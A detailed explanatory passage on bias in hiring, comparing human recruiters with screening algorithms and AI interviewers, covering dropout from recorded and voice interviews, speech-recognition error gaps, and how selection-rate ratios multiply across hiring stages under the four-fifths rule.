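The profiles in these experiments were much simpler than real resumes, and none of the experiments tested a complete hiring system. No published vendor records seem to give selection rates by age for hundreds of positions, as the pymetrics records do for race. The iTutorGroup case concerned a simple age limit, and the claims of older applicants against the software company Workday have yet to go to trial.

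Kline and colleagues found that contact gaps varied little between the outside companies whose software ran the employers' hiring websites, which is some indirect evidence that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between firms. But this comparison would miss a fault common to all the companies' software, and the researchers sent their applications before employers could screen resumes with today's language models.

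Selection rates by age would help if they covered narrow age bands and were reported separately for each position, but they would still mix the effect of age with that of experience. A vendor could separate the two by rerunning its applicants' resumes through the model with later graduation and employment dates, keeping the length of each job the same, and counting how many decisions changed.

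## Do algorithms produce larger gaps than human screeners?

Without a screening tool, a recruiter or manager usually chooses whom to interview, so whether the tool widens gaps depends on whom they would have chosen.

In most direct comparisons, women and minorities did at least as well with software as with human screeners. The main exception is a conventional prediction model that would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half.

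### The gap that human screeners produce

The best-known measurement is a correspondence study published in 2004, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented resumes. Resumes with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, an impact ratio of 0.67.

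A 2017 meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined 24 field experiments conducted since 1989. On average, white applicants got 36% more callbacks than Black applicants (a Black-to-white callback ratio of 0.74) and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap between Black and white applicants had not shrunk over the period.

Kline and colleagues found a smaller gap among the large US employers they tested between 2019 and 2021. These employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, a Black-to-white ratio of about 0.92 in contact rates. The researchers suggest that very large companies may be less biased than the employers in earlier studies. The invented applicants also got far more callbacks overall than those in earlier studies, so the same percentage-point gap is smaller relative to the callback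 rate.

Few of these firms had a gap close to the 2.1-point average. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 of the 108 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected about one of those to be a false positive. Gaps were larger in jobs that involve dealing with people, and smaller at federal contractors and more profitable firms.

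Men and women got the same number of contacts overall, but the gender gap varied between firms with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of firms favoured one sex by more than 2.7 points.

In the name-swap test that Gao and colleagues modelled on this study, GPT-3.5-turbo had a racial gap of 2.12 points, almost identical to the employers' average. Most of the newer models in that test had a slight gap in the opposite direction. When only names vary, current language models therefore look no worse than large employers, though some of those employers probably used software themselves.

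### A test that left minority hiring unchanged

In 2008 the economists David Autor and David Scarborough published a study of a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched, over about a year, from informal screening to a computerised job test. Minority hiring did not measurably change, even though minority applicants scored significantly lower on the test. New employees' median tenure rose by at least 10%, and the stores dismissed fewer of them for misconduct or poor work.

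If one group scores lower on a test, adopting the test reduces that group's hiring only if the previous method treated the group better. Suppose store managers, judging by impression, already passed minority applicants at 0.8 times the white rate. If the test passes them at the same relative rate, the gap does not change. The test can still improve hiring by picking better people within each group. The evidence comes from comparing stores before and after a change in screening, rather than comparing human and test decisions on the same applicants, and the test was much simpler than a modern resume model.

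### When a model can improve on the decisions it learned from

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, ran a more direct comparison at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict which would lead to a job offer, then used it to score about 40,000 new ones. Roughly 800 applicants had an estimated chance of at least 10%, and the company automatically interviewed a random half of them. Recruiters handled the other half and everyone below the threshold as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

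Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway and rejected another 30%. (The rest withdrew.) The people whom only the model wanted turned out well:

- They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters chose.
- They were 18% more likely to accept an offer.
- Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

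The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. However, the experiment only added interviews. A company that replaced its recruiters with the model would lose the candidates only the recruiters would have chosen, and some of those would be women and minorities. The 2020 text is a draft, and some of its comparisons are still blank.

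According to Cowgill, a model trained on recruiters' decisions could be less biased than the recruiters were because recruiters are inconsistent. They have moods and disagree with one another, so they sometimes interview people they would normally reject, and the data then include how those people performed.

Suppose that recruiters repeatedly choose between two types of candidate. The stronger type passes 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%, but the recruiters are biased towards the weaker type. The company's data count an application as a success only if it led to an offer, so a candidate who never had an interview counts as a failure. If recruiters choose the stronger type with probability $q$, and the pass rates are $p_1$ for the stronger type and $p_0$ for the weaker, the model will prefer the stronger type when

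$$q\,p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0$$

| How often recruiters choose the stronger type | Offers to the stronger type, per 100 choices | Offers to the weaker type, per 100 choices | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 22.5 | Always the weaker type |
| 40% | 24 | 18 | Always the stronger type |

In this example, the model corrects the recruiters' bias above a threshold of one-third. Below that, it is worse than the recruiters because it always makes a choice that they made three times out of four. Whether a model reduces or increases a bias can therefore depend on how consistent the bias was. Cowgill points out that recruiters may vary enough in how they treat college grades for a model to correct their mistakes, but their treatment of race or gender may be too consistent. If the interviewers are also strongly biased, inconsistency among the recruiters will not help.

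The same theory shows why a model's weights are a poor guide to its effect. A model can deduct points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters would have penalised them more. Amazon's models marked down the word "women's", which was clearly a fault, but we cannot tell from that alone whether women would have done worse with the models than with Amazon's recruiters.

### A bonus for unfamiliar applicants

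Cowgill's company got its useful variation by accident, but an employer can also seek it deliberately by interviewing some people because it knows little about applicants like them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their resumes, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

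The researchers built two models. Both started from the same data, the applicants whom the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and both predicted whether the firm would hire a person it interviewed. Neither tried to copy the recruiters' choices. The first, a supervised learning model, simply picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The second added an *exploration bonus*:

1. It estimates the applicant's chance of being hired, $\hat{p}(x)$, from a list of characteristics $x$ such as degrees, work experience and demographics.
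2. It measures how far $x$ is from the average $\bar{x}$ in the training data.
3. It gives more weight to differences on which the training data vary little. A matrix $V$, which adds up the variation across everyone in the data, does this.
4. It multiplies the result by 1.96 and adds it to the estimate:

$$\text{score} = \hat{p}(x) + 1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})'\,V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}$$

5. It selects the applicants with the highest scores. After every 100 applicants it adds any new interview results to the data and recalculates.

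The score is roughly the most optimistic estimate that the data allow. Suppose the only characteristic is whether someone has a theatre degree, and the model predicts that the firm would hire 8% of theatre graduates and 12% of everyone else:

| Interviewed so far | Theatre graduate's score | Anyone else's score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 theatre graduates, 2,250 others | 8% + 11.8% = 19.8% | 12% + 1.3% = 13.3% |
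| 2,000 theatre graduates, 6,000 others | 8% + 3.8% = 11.8% | 12% + 1.3% = 13.3% |

At first the theatre graduate ranks higher, because the 8% estimate is based on only 250 people and could easily be too low. If the estimate is still 8% after 2,000 interviews, the bonus has shrunk and the theatre graduate ranks below the others. The supervised model would have ranked the others higher from the start. If the true figure for theatre graduates were 15%, that model would have been unlikely to correct its estimate, because it gets new data only on the people it selects.

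Li and colleagues then had both models choose from applicants from 2018 and early 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. They also tried a version of the bonus model without race, ethnicity or gender, and a supervised model with a quota that matched the shortlist to the applicant pool.

| | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
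| All applicants | 13.3% | 58.2% | 28.5% | – |
| Chosen by recruiters | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 27% |
| Model with bonus, group hidden | 14.1% | 63.3% | 22.6% | Slightly under 27% |
| Supervised model with quota | 18.6% | 57.7% | 23.7% | About 10% |

Both main models chose more women than the recruiters did. Women were 34% of the recruiters' choices, 41% of the supervised model's and 38% of the bonus model's. But the supervised model also widened the racial gap, so whether it was "more biased" than the recruiters depends on the group.

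The bonus changed the racial mix a great deal, even though Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average. This is probably in part because the strict cutoff magnifies small differences in scores. The bonus rewards any unusual combination of characteristics, not race as such. Asian applicants, the largest group, got larger bonuses once the model no longer had information about race.

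The quota did badly on the firm's own measure because it applied within each batch of 100 applicants. It required selecting about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, whether that batch contained several strong ones or none. A quota applied over a longer period might have done better.

### How good were the people the models chose?

The hire rates in the table are partly estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred those people's results from similar applicants whom the firm did interview. As a simpler check, they took only the interviewed applicants, whose results were known, and ranked them by each model's score and by how likely recruiters were to pick someone with that resume. The firm hired 18% of those in the supervised model's top quarter but not the recruiters', compared with 7% of those in the recruiters'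 top quarter but not the model's. For the bonus model, the figures were 20% and 6%.

That is strong evidence that the recruiters were poor at predicting who would get a job at their own firm. The evidence on how well they predicted job performance is weaker, because the researchers had performance ratings for only 180 employees. Among those employees, recruiters' preferences were negatively correlated with top ratings, while the models' scores had a zero or positive correlation.

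The long-run effect of the bonus is also uncertain. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants that the model chose did not fall over the 16 months, but the researchers saw little sign that either model learned in that time. In simulations where the quality of Black applicants rose steadily, the bonus model detected the improvement sooner. When their quality fell, it selected far fewer of them, so the bonus does not guarantee a minimum number from each group.

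### Showing the software's score to human evaluators

In the studies by Cowgill and by Li and colleagues, applicants behaved the same way whoever was judging them. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested whether that is realistic. They advertised a real web developer job in the United States, and 726 people expressed interest. They gave everyone the same five written interview questions, but told some that a hiring team would assess the answers and others that artificial intelligence would.

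With a hiring team, 52% of the women and 60% of the men completed the application. With AI, women's completion rate rose by 18 percentage points and men's fell by 13. As a result, women made up 29% of completed applications instead of 22%, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In a separate survey, women who worked in technology expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI. This may explain why women's completion rate rose, but the drop among men is harder to explain.

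In the second experiment, the researchers paid 507 people in the technology industry, most with hiring experience, to each rate four of the applicants from 0 to 100. Some raters saw the applicants' first names, some saw no names, and some saw the names and a score from a commercial interview tool.

| What evaluators saw | Men's average advantage over women |
|---|---|
| Names | 2.9 points |
| No names | No significant gap |
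| Names and the software's score | 1.1 points, not significant |

The researchers' conclusion that the software's score closed the gender gap is slightly too strong for average ratings. The gap was significant in one group and not in the other, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant (p = 0.22). The evidence is better for the top-rated applicants, who matter most for a shortlist. At the 90th percentile of ratings, the gap changed significantly (p = 0.02). Hiding names also removed the gap, so an employer that only wanted to fix its evaluators' ratings could do so without buying software.

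Avery and colleagues then combined the two effects in a constructed sample. Using AI at both steps raised the share of women at the 90th percentile by 7.7 percentage points, or 160%, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 12.5%. At the very top of the ratings, most of the change came from the evaluators, while in the middle it came from who had completed the application.

The tool itself gave men and women similar average scores, 30 and 32. The researchers calculate that it would have to be substantially biased against women to leave them worse off than without AI. That calculation assumes that evaluators would trust a biased tool just as much, and that women would still apply if its bias became known.

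The experiments do not show whether the highly rated applicants would have been good web developers. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, which tracked applicants' later careers, found that an AI assessment was better than recruiters at predicting their success in finding work.

### Which human screener?

All these comparisons depend on which human screeners are used as the baseline. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th for similar jobs. The applicants whom strict recruiters passed were no more likely to be hired than those whom lenient recruiters passed.

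The department that does the screening also matters. In *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Sarabi and Lehmann (2025) describe a multinational technology company that moved shortlisting from line managers to human resources (HR). Managers still made the final decision, but the hiring of women rose by 9.2 percent. If that is a relative increase, a company that used to hire 100 women would now hire about 109. Sarabi and Lehmann attribute the change to HR's more objective evaluations, as managers short of time had relied more on subjective impressions.

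Kline and colleagues similarly found, in a much larger sample, that racial gaps were much smaller at firms where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers. This correlation may not be causal, because firms with central recruiting may differ in other ways. But it suggests that some of the benefit people credit to algorithms could come from having one trained team apply the same standards to everyone. Software will look better in a study that compares it with hurried line managers than in one that compares it with such a team.

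### A smaller gap can still be adverse impact

The four-fifths rule compares groups with each other, not a new method with the old one, so a tool can improve on an employer's recruiters and still fail it. The table of shortlists from the Fortune 500 company shows this clearly. Dividing each group's share of the shortlist by its share of the applicants gives its relative selection rate, and from these the impact ratios follow:

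| Chosen by | Group with the highest rate | Impact ratios of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | White | Asian 0.82, Black or Hispanic 0.60 |
| Supervised model | White | Asian 0.68, Black or Hispanic 0.22 |
| Model with bonus | Black or Hispanic | White 0.63, Asian 0.40 |
| Model with bonus, group hidden | Asian | Black or Hispanic 0.97, White 0.73 |

Every method has at least one ratio below 0.8, and the sample of about 40,000 applicants is too large for chance to explain those gaps. The bonus removed the disadvantage for Black and Hispanic applicants but created a large one for Asian applicants. These ratios pool several kinds of job, so ratios for particular positions could be higher or lower.

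The bonus model is also the least realistic of the tools. Li and colleagues built it and ran it on old records, and no employer has used it to choose anyone. They found no report of a company using such a method, and believe that most commercial hiring algorithms rely on supervised learning. In their data, supervised learning cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. Cowgill tested a tool that a company had built, as did Avery and colleagues, but each study covered only one tool and one type of technical job.

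Vendor records cannot settle the question either. The average gap for Black applicants was 29 points at the affected pymetrics positions and 2.1 points at large employers, but the invented applicants to large employers were matched on qualifications, whereas the pymetrics applicants were not. Nobody has reported how human recruiters would have treated the pymetrics applicants, so the software may have widened the gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged.

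Even where human screeners and software produce the same average gap, they may distribute it differently across employers. If the firms that Kline and colleagues tested all bought the same model, with a gap equal to their average, the gap would shrink at the firms where it is now largest and grow at those where it is smallest.

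## What changes when software conducts or scores the interview?

Once applicants have sent in a resume, they need do nothing more for software to screen it. An interview with software takes another ten to forty minutes, and many people decide not to do it. It can therefore change a shortlist in two ways, through who finishes the interview and through how the people who finish are scored. For any group,

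$$\text{share shortlisted} = \text{share who finish} \times \text{share of finishers shortlisted}$$

Dropping out is in effect a selection stage of its own, although the applicants do the selecting.

### Who finishes a recorded interview

The best evidence on both parts comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), by Avery, Ip, Leibbrandt and Vecci. From April 2024 they advertised real jobs in the United States for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to different next steps:

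| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Asynchronous interview | 2,535 | 40% |

Compared with the first group, the live interview reduced the share of people who continued by 17 percentage points, and the asynchronous interview reduced it by 45. Clicking a link takes very little effort, so the 28-point difference between the two kinds of interview matters more to an employer that would interview people anyway. That figure is less precise, because only 94 people were invited to a Zoom interview.

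Men and women were about equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete the asynchronous interview. There was no similar gap by race.

The recording itself seems to have deterred applicants more than the prospect of AI scoring. Telling applicants that AI would score their answers lowered completion by 3 points, which could be chance, while asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6. In the earlier experiment with written interviews, run by three of the same researchers, women were much more likely to finish when they expected AI to assess them, but there was no similar effect here.

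In the researchers' data, 44% of applicants with the top 10% of resume scores finished the asynchronous interview, compared with 40% of all applicants. The researchers say that these interviews deter the most qualified applicants. An employer does lose more than half of its best applicants this way, but they drop out about as often as everyone else.

### Why a screen changes who applies

An applicant has to weigh the chance of getting the job against the trouble of trying. The researchers write this as a condition for completing the interview:

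$$\text{chance of success} \times \text{value of the job} - \text{cost} \geq \text{value of other options}$$

Suppose the job is worth $3,000 more to someone than their next best option, and the interview takes $30 worth of their time. They should do the interview if their chance of getting the job is at least 1%.

To find out what changes this calculation, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job advertisements and a hypothetical invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. People invited to a recorded interview guessed that 35% of applicants had received an invitation, while those invited to a live interview guessed 21%. The recorded group also rated their format as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the live format), but did not expect it to take more effort.

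In the example, an applicant invited to a live interview would put their chance of getting the job at 1.5% if they believed that 21% of applicants had been invited, but at 0.9% if they believed that 35% had. At 0.9% they would give up, even though the job and the interview were the same.

Koren's *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2024) models this more generally. Adding a gatekeeper, a preliminary screen before the employer's main evaluation, changes how likely applicants think they are to succeed, and so changes who applies and who completes the application. An accurate screen gives weak applicants a reason to stay away. But good applicants from one group may also stay away if they expect the screen to mark them down, and the employer's pass rates will not show that they are missing.

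This could explain why women drop out more, if they expect worse treatment or have less free time. The survey does not establish whether it does, because beliefs about competition and fairness predicted willingness to finish among both men and women.

### Scoring the same recordings twice

Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the 1,019 completed asynchronous interviews, using the same criteria. On average, the tool rated women 0.25 standard deviations above men. The recruiters rated women 0.11 below men, though that gap could be due to chance. The tool rated under-represented minorities, who were mostly Black and Hispanic, 0.19 standard deviations above other applicants, while the recruiters rated them 0.14 below.

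The shortlists differed accordingly:

| | Women | Under-represented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finished | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Recruiters' top 25% | 37.1% | 30.3% |
| Software's top 25% | 51.9% | 37.4% |
| Software's top 10% | 57.8% | 42.0% |

At the 25% cutoff, the share of women was almost 15 percentage points higher on the software's list than on the recruiters' list, and the share of minority applicants was 7 points higher. The recruiters gave so many tied scores that their top 10% and top 25% were the same list, so only the 25% lists can be compared fairly.

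The software read transcripts, while the recruiters heard every applicant's voice and saw the faces of those who recorded video, so the comparison does not establish that the software was less biased than people. Recruiters who read transcripts might have produced a list more similar to the software's. Four recruiters are also a small sample.

The software's scores predicted applicants' later careers only modestly better than the recruiters' scores did. Applicants whom the software scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role within a year, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. The software's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in this outcome. The researchers found no sign that either score predicted better for one sex or racial group than another. However, whether someone finds a job depends on other employers,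 who may themselves be biased, and does not show how well the person would have done the job they applied for.

### Does the scoring gain make up for the women who drop out?

The researchers do not combine the two effects, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Women made up about 44% of applicants. If 40% of applicants finished, and men were 5.1 points more likely to finish than women, then about 37% of women and 42% of men finished. Women would then make up 41% of those who finished, which matches the actual figure.

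| | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the interview | 37% | 42% | 0.88 |
| Finishers on the recruiters' list | 22.5% | 26.7% | 0.84 |
| Finishers on the software's list | 31.5% | 20.5% | 1.54 |
| **All invited, recruiters' list** | 8.4% | 11.3% | 0.74 |
| **All invited, software's list** | 11.7% | 8.6% | 1.35 |

If the employer had used live interviews, men and women had turned up at equal rates, and recruiters had scored them as they scored the recordings, the ratio would have been 0.84. Moving to recorded interviews scored by software raises it to 1.35, because women gain more from the software's scoring than they lose from their lower completion rate. Women's share of a fixed-length shortlist would rise from about 40% to 52%. The two effects would cancel out if women completed recorded interviews at about 55% of the men's rate.

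This result depends on several assumptions:

- Men and women would attend live interviews equally often. The group that only had to click a link supports this, but the Zoom group was too small to check.
- Recruiters would treat men and women the same way in a live conversation as on a recording.
- The shortlist takes the top quarter of finishers. With more people finishing live interviews, a list of the same length would need a stricter cutoff, and the recruiters' tied scores make it impossible to see what that would do.
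- Pooling the three jobs does not distort the result. This is doubtful, because women were 71% of applicants for the content job and 21% for the programming job.

When the researchers controlled for characteristics such as education, experience and the job applied for, women's advantage in the software's scores fell from 0.19 to about 0.10 points on the five-point scale. If their advantage on the shortlist also shrank by about half, the ratio among finishers would be roughly 1.24 and the combined ratio about 1.09, so the gain would still outweigh the loss.

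Women fare worst when the interview is recorded and recruiters score it, because they are less likely than men to finish the interview and less likely to be selected if they do. Among everyone invited, their selection rate is 0.74 of men's, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Among finishers alone, the ratio is above 0.8, so whether the process meets the rule depends on who is counted. The software's list favors women. Men's selection rate is 0.65 of women's among finishers and 0.74 among everyone invited. Both ratios fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are too large to be chance.

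Minority applicants finished about as often as others, so the calculation for them is simpler. Among finishers, their selection rate was 0.91 times that of other applicants with the recruiters and 1.25 times with the software.

### A conversation instead of a recording

Unlike an asynchronous interview, an AI interview such as micro1's can include follow-up questions. In the larger of two experiments by Aka and colleagues (two of whom work for micro1), the platform invited 25,536 applicants for a junior engineering job to an AI interview, and 75% did not complete it. Another 8,957 went straight to a recruiter. Recruiters chose 35 people from each group for a final interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which group they came from.

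Of those chosen with the help of the AI interview, 54% passed, compared with 34% of those chosen from resumes. With only 70 finalists, a difference that large could be chance. The smaller experiment gives firmer evidence, because everyone in it had completed the AI interview and only the recruiters' information varied. In that experiment, 46% of the people chosen by recruiters who saw the AI report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen by recruiters who didn't see it. The report seems to help recruiters predict which candidates a hiring manager will approve, though neither experiment measured job performance.

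The researchers do not report shortlists or final results by gender, but they do report that women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. About a quarter of applicants finished, so women's completion rate was roughly 0.95 times men's, a smaller shortfall than in the recorded interviews.

Ranking applicants by AI interview score instead of resume score also favored people early in their careers. The applicants who gained the most averaged 2.7 years of experience, while those who lost the most averaged 5.6. Each extra year of experience also raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. This effect could add up for much older applicants, but the average applicant was 25, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

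The interview also moves work from the employer to applicants. The researchers estimate that candidates spent about 53 hours for each hour the interview saved a recruiter. This is hardest on people with little time to spare, such as those with children or a second job.

### A voice interviewer in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a much larger experiment on applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and a human recruiter always decided whether to make an offer. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.)

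| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The firm's recruiters had mostly expected the AI interviews to lead to the same number of offers or fewer. The 2026 version of the paper adds that the people hired were no less productive.

About 60% of the applicants were women, but the main results do not compare offers to men and women, so they cannot show whether the AI interviewer changed the gender gap. The only result on gender is from a survey, in which 3.30% of respondents interviewed by AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reads too much into this difference by presenting it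 as a sign that the AI interviewers avoided some biases. Only 14% of the people surveyed responded, the 5.98% represents 22 people, and the question was about how applicants felt, not whether they got the job.

Recruiters also weighed interviews and test scores differently when AI conducted the interview. At the firm's recruitment sites, where the data on this are best, a recruiter's rating of the interview counted about half as much towards an offer, and the score on a written English test counted for more. If one group does worse on that test, an AI interviewer could widen the gap in offers even if it treats everyone identically.

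### Where the experiments disagree about who drops out

| Experiment | Interview | Who did not finish | Stronger applicants | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Brave New World of Hiring* | Recorded answers to five questions | 60% of those invited | Dropped out about as often as others | Dropped out more, by 5.1 points |
| Aka and colleagues | AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes | 75% of those invited | Dropped out slightly less if they had better resumes | Dropped out more, by 1.3 to 1.5 points |
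| Jabarian and Henkel | Phone call with AI, typically about 10 minutes | 5% of calls ended because the applicant refused to talk to AI | Chose a human more often | No comparison in the main results |

The 5% and the 75% measure different things. The 5% is a share of conversations that took place, so it leaves out anyone who never answered the phone. The 75% includes people who would have lost interest anyway. In the first experiment, 15% did not even click a link.

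The interviews also required different amounts of effort. Ten minutes on the phone is reasonable to ask of someone who wants a call-centre job, and the AI agent could call at any hour. A software engineer who may have applied to dozens of firms would find it more of a burden to prepare recorded answers or spend 40 minutes on questions and a coding task.

The researchers also disagree about what dropping out means. Aka and colleagues regard it as useful information about motivation. Five months later, 21.1% of people who had finished the AI interview and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0% of those who had never finished. Applicants' chance of passing, estimated from their other characteristics, did not predict whether they finished the interview after controlling for resume scores and background. On this view, employers mostly lose people who were not looking very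 hard for a job.

That may be true on average, but the loss can still do harm. Gender, education, experience and resume score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so the employer cannot tell uninterested applicants from busy ones. Aka and colleagues also say the earlier study found that the loss was concentrated among the most qualified applicants, but that study's completion rates do not support this. The two experiments' results are more similar than they appear, since in both, strong applicants left in large numbers and women left somewhat more often than men.

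In the Philippine study, 78% of applicants who were given a choice chose the AI interviewer, and they scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which covers a follow-up study, also warns that offering a choice alters who gets hired. An employer that lets applicants choose should therefore not compare the two groups' pass rates as if applicants had been randomly assigned.

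### When the software mishears

Software that scores what an applicant says usually works from a transcript made by a speech-recognition program. The standard measure of its mistakes is the *word error rate*:

$$\frac{\text{words replaced} + \text{words missed} + \text{words added}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

The best-known comparison, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since, so those rates are out of date, but accents still cause errors. In 2025 Natalie Sheard, a legal researcher at the University of Melbourne, reported one hiring vendor's own error rates, which were under 10% for native English speakers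 in the United States and between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers, depending on their accent.

Transcription errors can affect a score directly. The tool in *A Brave New World of Hiring* scores answers partly by which words they contain, so saying "team", for example, raises the score for teamwork. Suppose an applicant says "team" twice and the program gets each word wrong independently. Both instances would be lost 1% of the time at a 10% error rate, and about 5% of the time at a 22% error rate. A model that uses whole sentences may recover some of the meaning, but it can also score a garbled transcript as a confused answer.

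Despite transcription errors, that tool gave minority applicants higher scores than the recruiters did. This is some reassurance about its overall effect on Black and Hispanic applicants for technology jobs in the United States. The researchers did not examine people with strong foreign accents separately, so the result is little evidence about them. In the Philippine experiment, the voice agent had technical failures in 7% of conversations, but the main results do not show whether failures were more common for some speakers than for others.

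Speech recognition often does very badly with deaf speakers, and deaf applicants may be unable to follow spoken questions without accurate captions. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups raised both problems in a complaint they filed in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC, against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue. The complaint concerns a deaf Indigenous woman, identified as D.K., who worked for Intuit and applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit required a HireVue video interview, refused her request for a human captioner, and then turned her down with feedback advising her to practise active listening.

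Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring for this interview. Even if that is correct, it would not resolve the complaint about captions. An employer that used no automated scores could still disadvantage a deaf applicant who cannot follow the questions. An audit that compared only the scores of people who finished would miss anyone who gave up for that reason.

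## How do gaps at successive stages combine?

For recorded interviews, multiplying women's relative completion rate by their relative shortlisting rate gave a single ratio for everyone invited. The same method works for any number of stages. Suppose a group's selection rate is $s_1$ at the first stage, $s_2$ at the second and so on, where each rate counts only the people who reached that stage. A member of the group then has this chance of getting the job:

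$$P(\text{hired}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_k$$

Dividing women's chance by men's gives

$$\frac{P_W}{P_M} = \frac{s_1^W}{s_1^M} \times \frac{s_2^W}{s_2^M} \times \dots \times \frac{s_k^W}{s_k^M}$$

The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, whether people or software make the decisions.

### Small gaps can produce a large one

Suppose 3,000 men and 3,000 women apply for similar posts at one employer, and women pass each of two stages at 0.85 times the men's rate:

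| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 3,000 | 3,000 | – |
| Pass screening | 600 (20%) | 510 (17%) | 0.85 |
| Get the job after an interview | 120 (20%) | 87 (17%) | 0.85 |
| **Get the job, out of all who applied** | 4% | 2.9% | 0.72 |

Each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole does not. The gap in hires is also statistically significant ($z$ = 2.3), so the process has adverse impact even though neither stage does. An employer that tested the interview stage on its own would not find a significant difference ($z$ = 1.3), because so few people reach it.

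The more stages a hiring process has, the closer each stage's ratio must be to 1 to keep the overall ratio at 0.8. If the ratios are the same at every stage, each must be about 0.89 with two stages and about 0.96 with five.

### A later stage can cancel an earlier gap

Now suppose that women pass screening at 0.70 times the men's rate but pass interviews at 1.40 times the men's rate. Of the same 6,000 applicants, 600 men and 420 women reach an interview, and the employer hires 120 of the men and 118 of the women. The overall ratio is 0.98, so anyone who looked only at the hires would miss the gap at screening.

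But 180 women missed an interview that they would have had at the men's rate. The later advantage did nothing for them, since it went to women who had already passed screening. The hiring figures also don't show why women did better in interviews. The interviewers may have favoured women, or screening may have held women to a higher standard, so that those who passed were stronger than the men. (What the survivors' results can reveal, and whether equal final results are a legal defence, are separate questions.)

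A later stage can correct an earlier gap only up to a point, because interviewers can hire at most all the women who pass screening. If screening passes 2% of women and the employer hires 4% of male applicants, the ratio of women's overall hiring rate to men's cannot exceed 0.5. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about an employer that interviews only one or two people from a minority.

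Within that limit, the expected number of hires from each group is the same whichever stage the employer adjusts. Bower and colleagues imagine 90 majority and 10 minority applicants who are equally qualified on average, 20 interviews and two jobs. If the employer gives minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview and then treats all interviewees alike, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires 1.5 and 0.5 on average. If it gives everyone the same chance of an interview and then gives minority interviewees three times the majority's chance of being hired, it interviews 18 and 2 but hires the same average numbers. If it triples the minority's chance of an interview and then cuts their chance of being hired to a third of the majority's, the average hires are 1.8 and 0.2, the same proportions as the applicants.

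### Keeping the comparison consistent

The product rule works only if every stage uses the same reference group. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the reference group changes whenever the favoured group does. In the example where the gaps cancel, an audit would report an impact ratio of 0.70 for women at screening and 0.71 for men in interviews. Multiplying these would give 0.50, which is not the overall ratio for either group.

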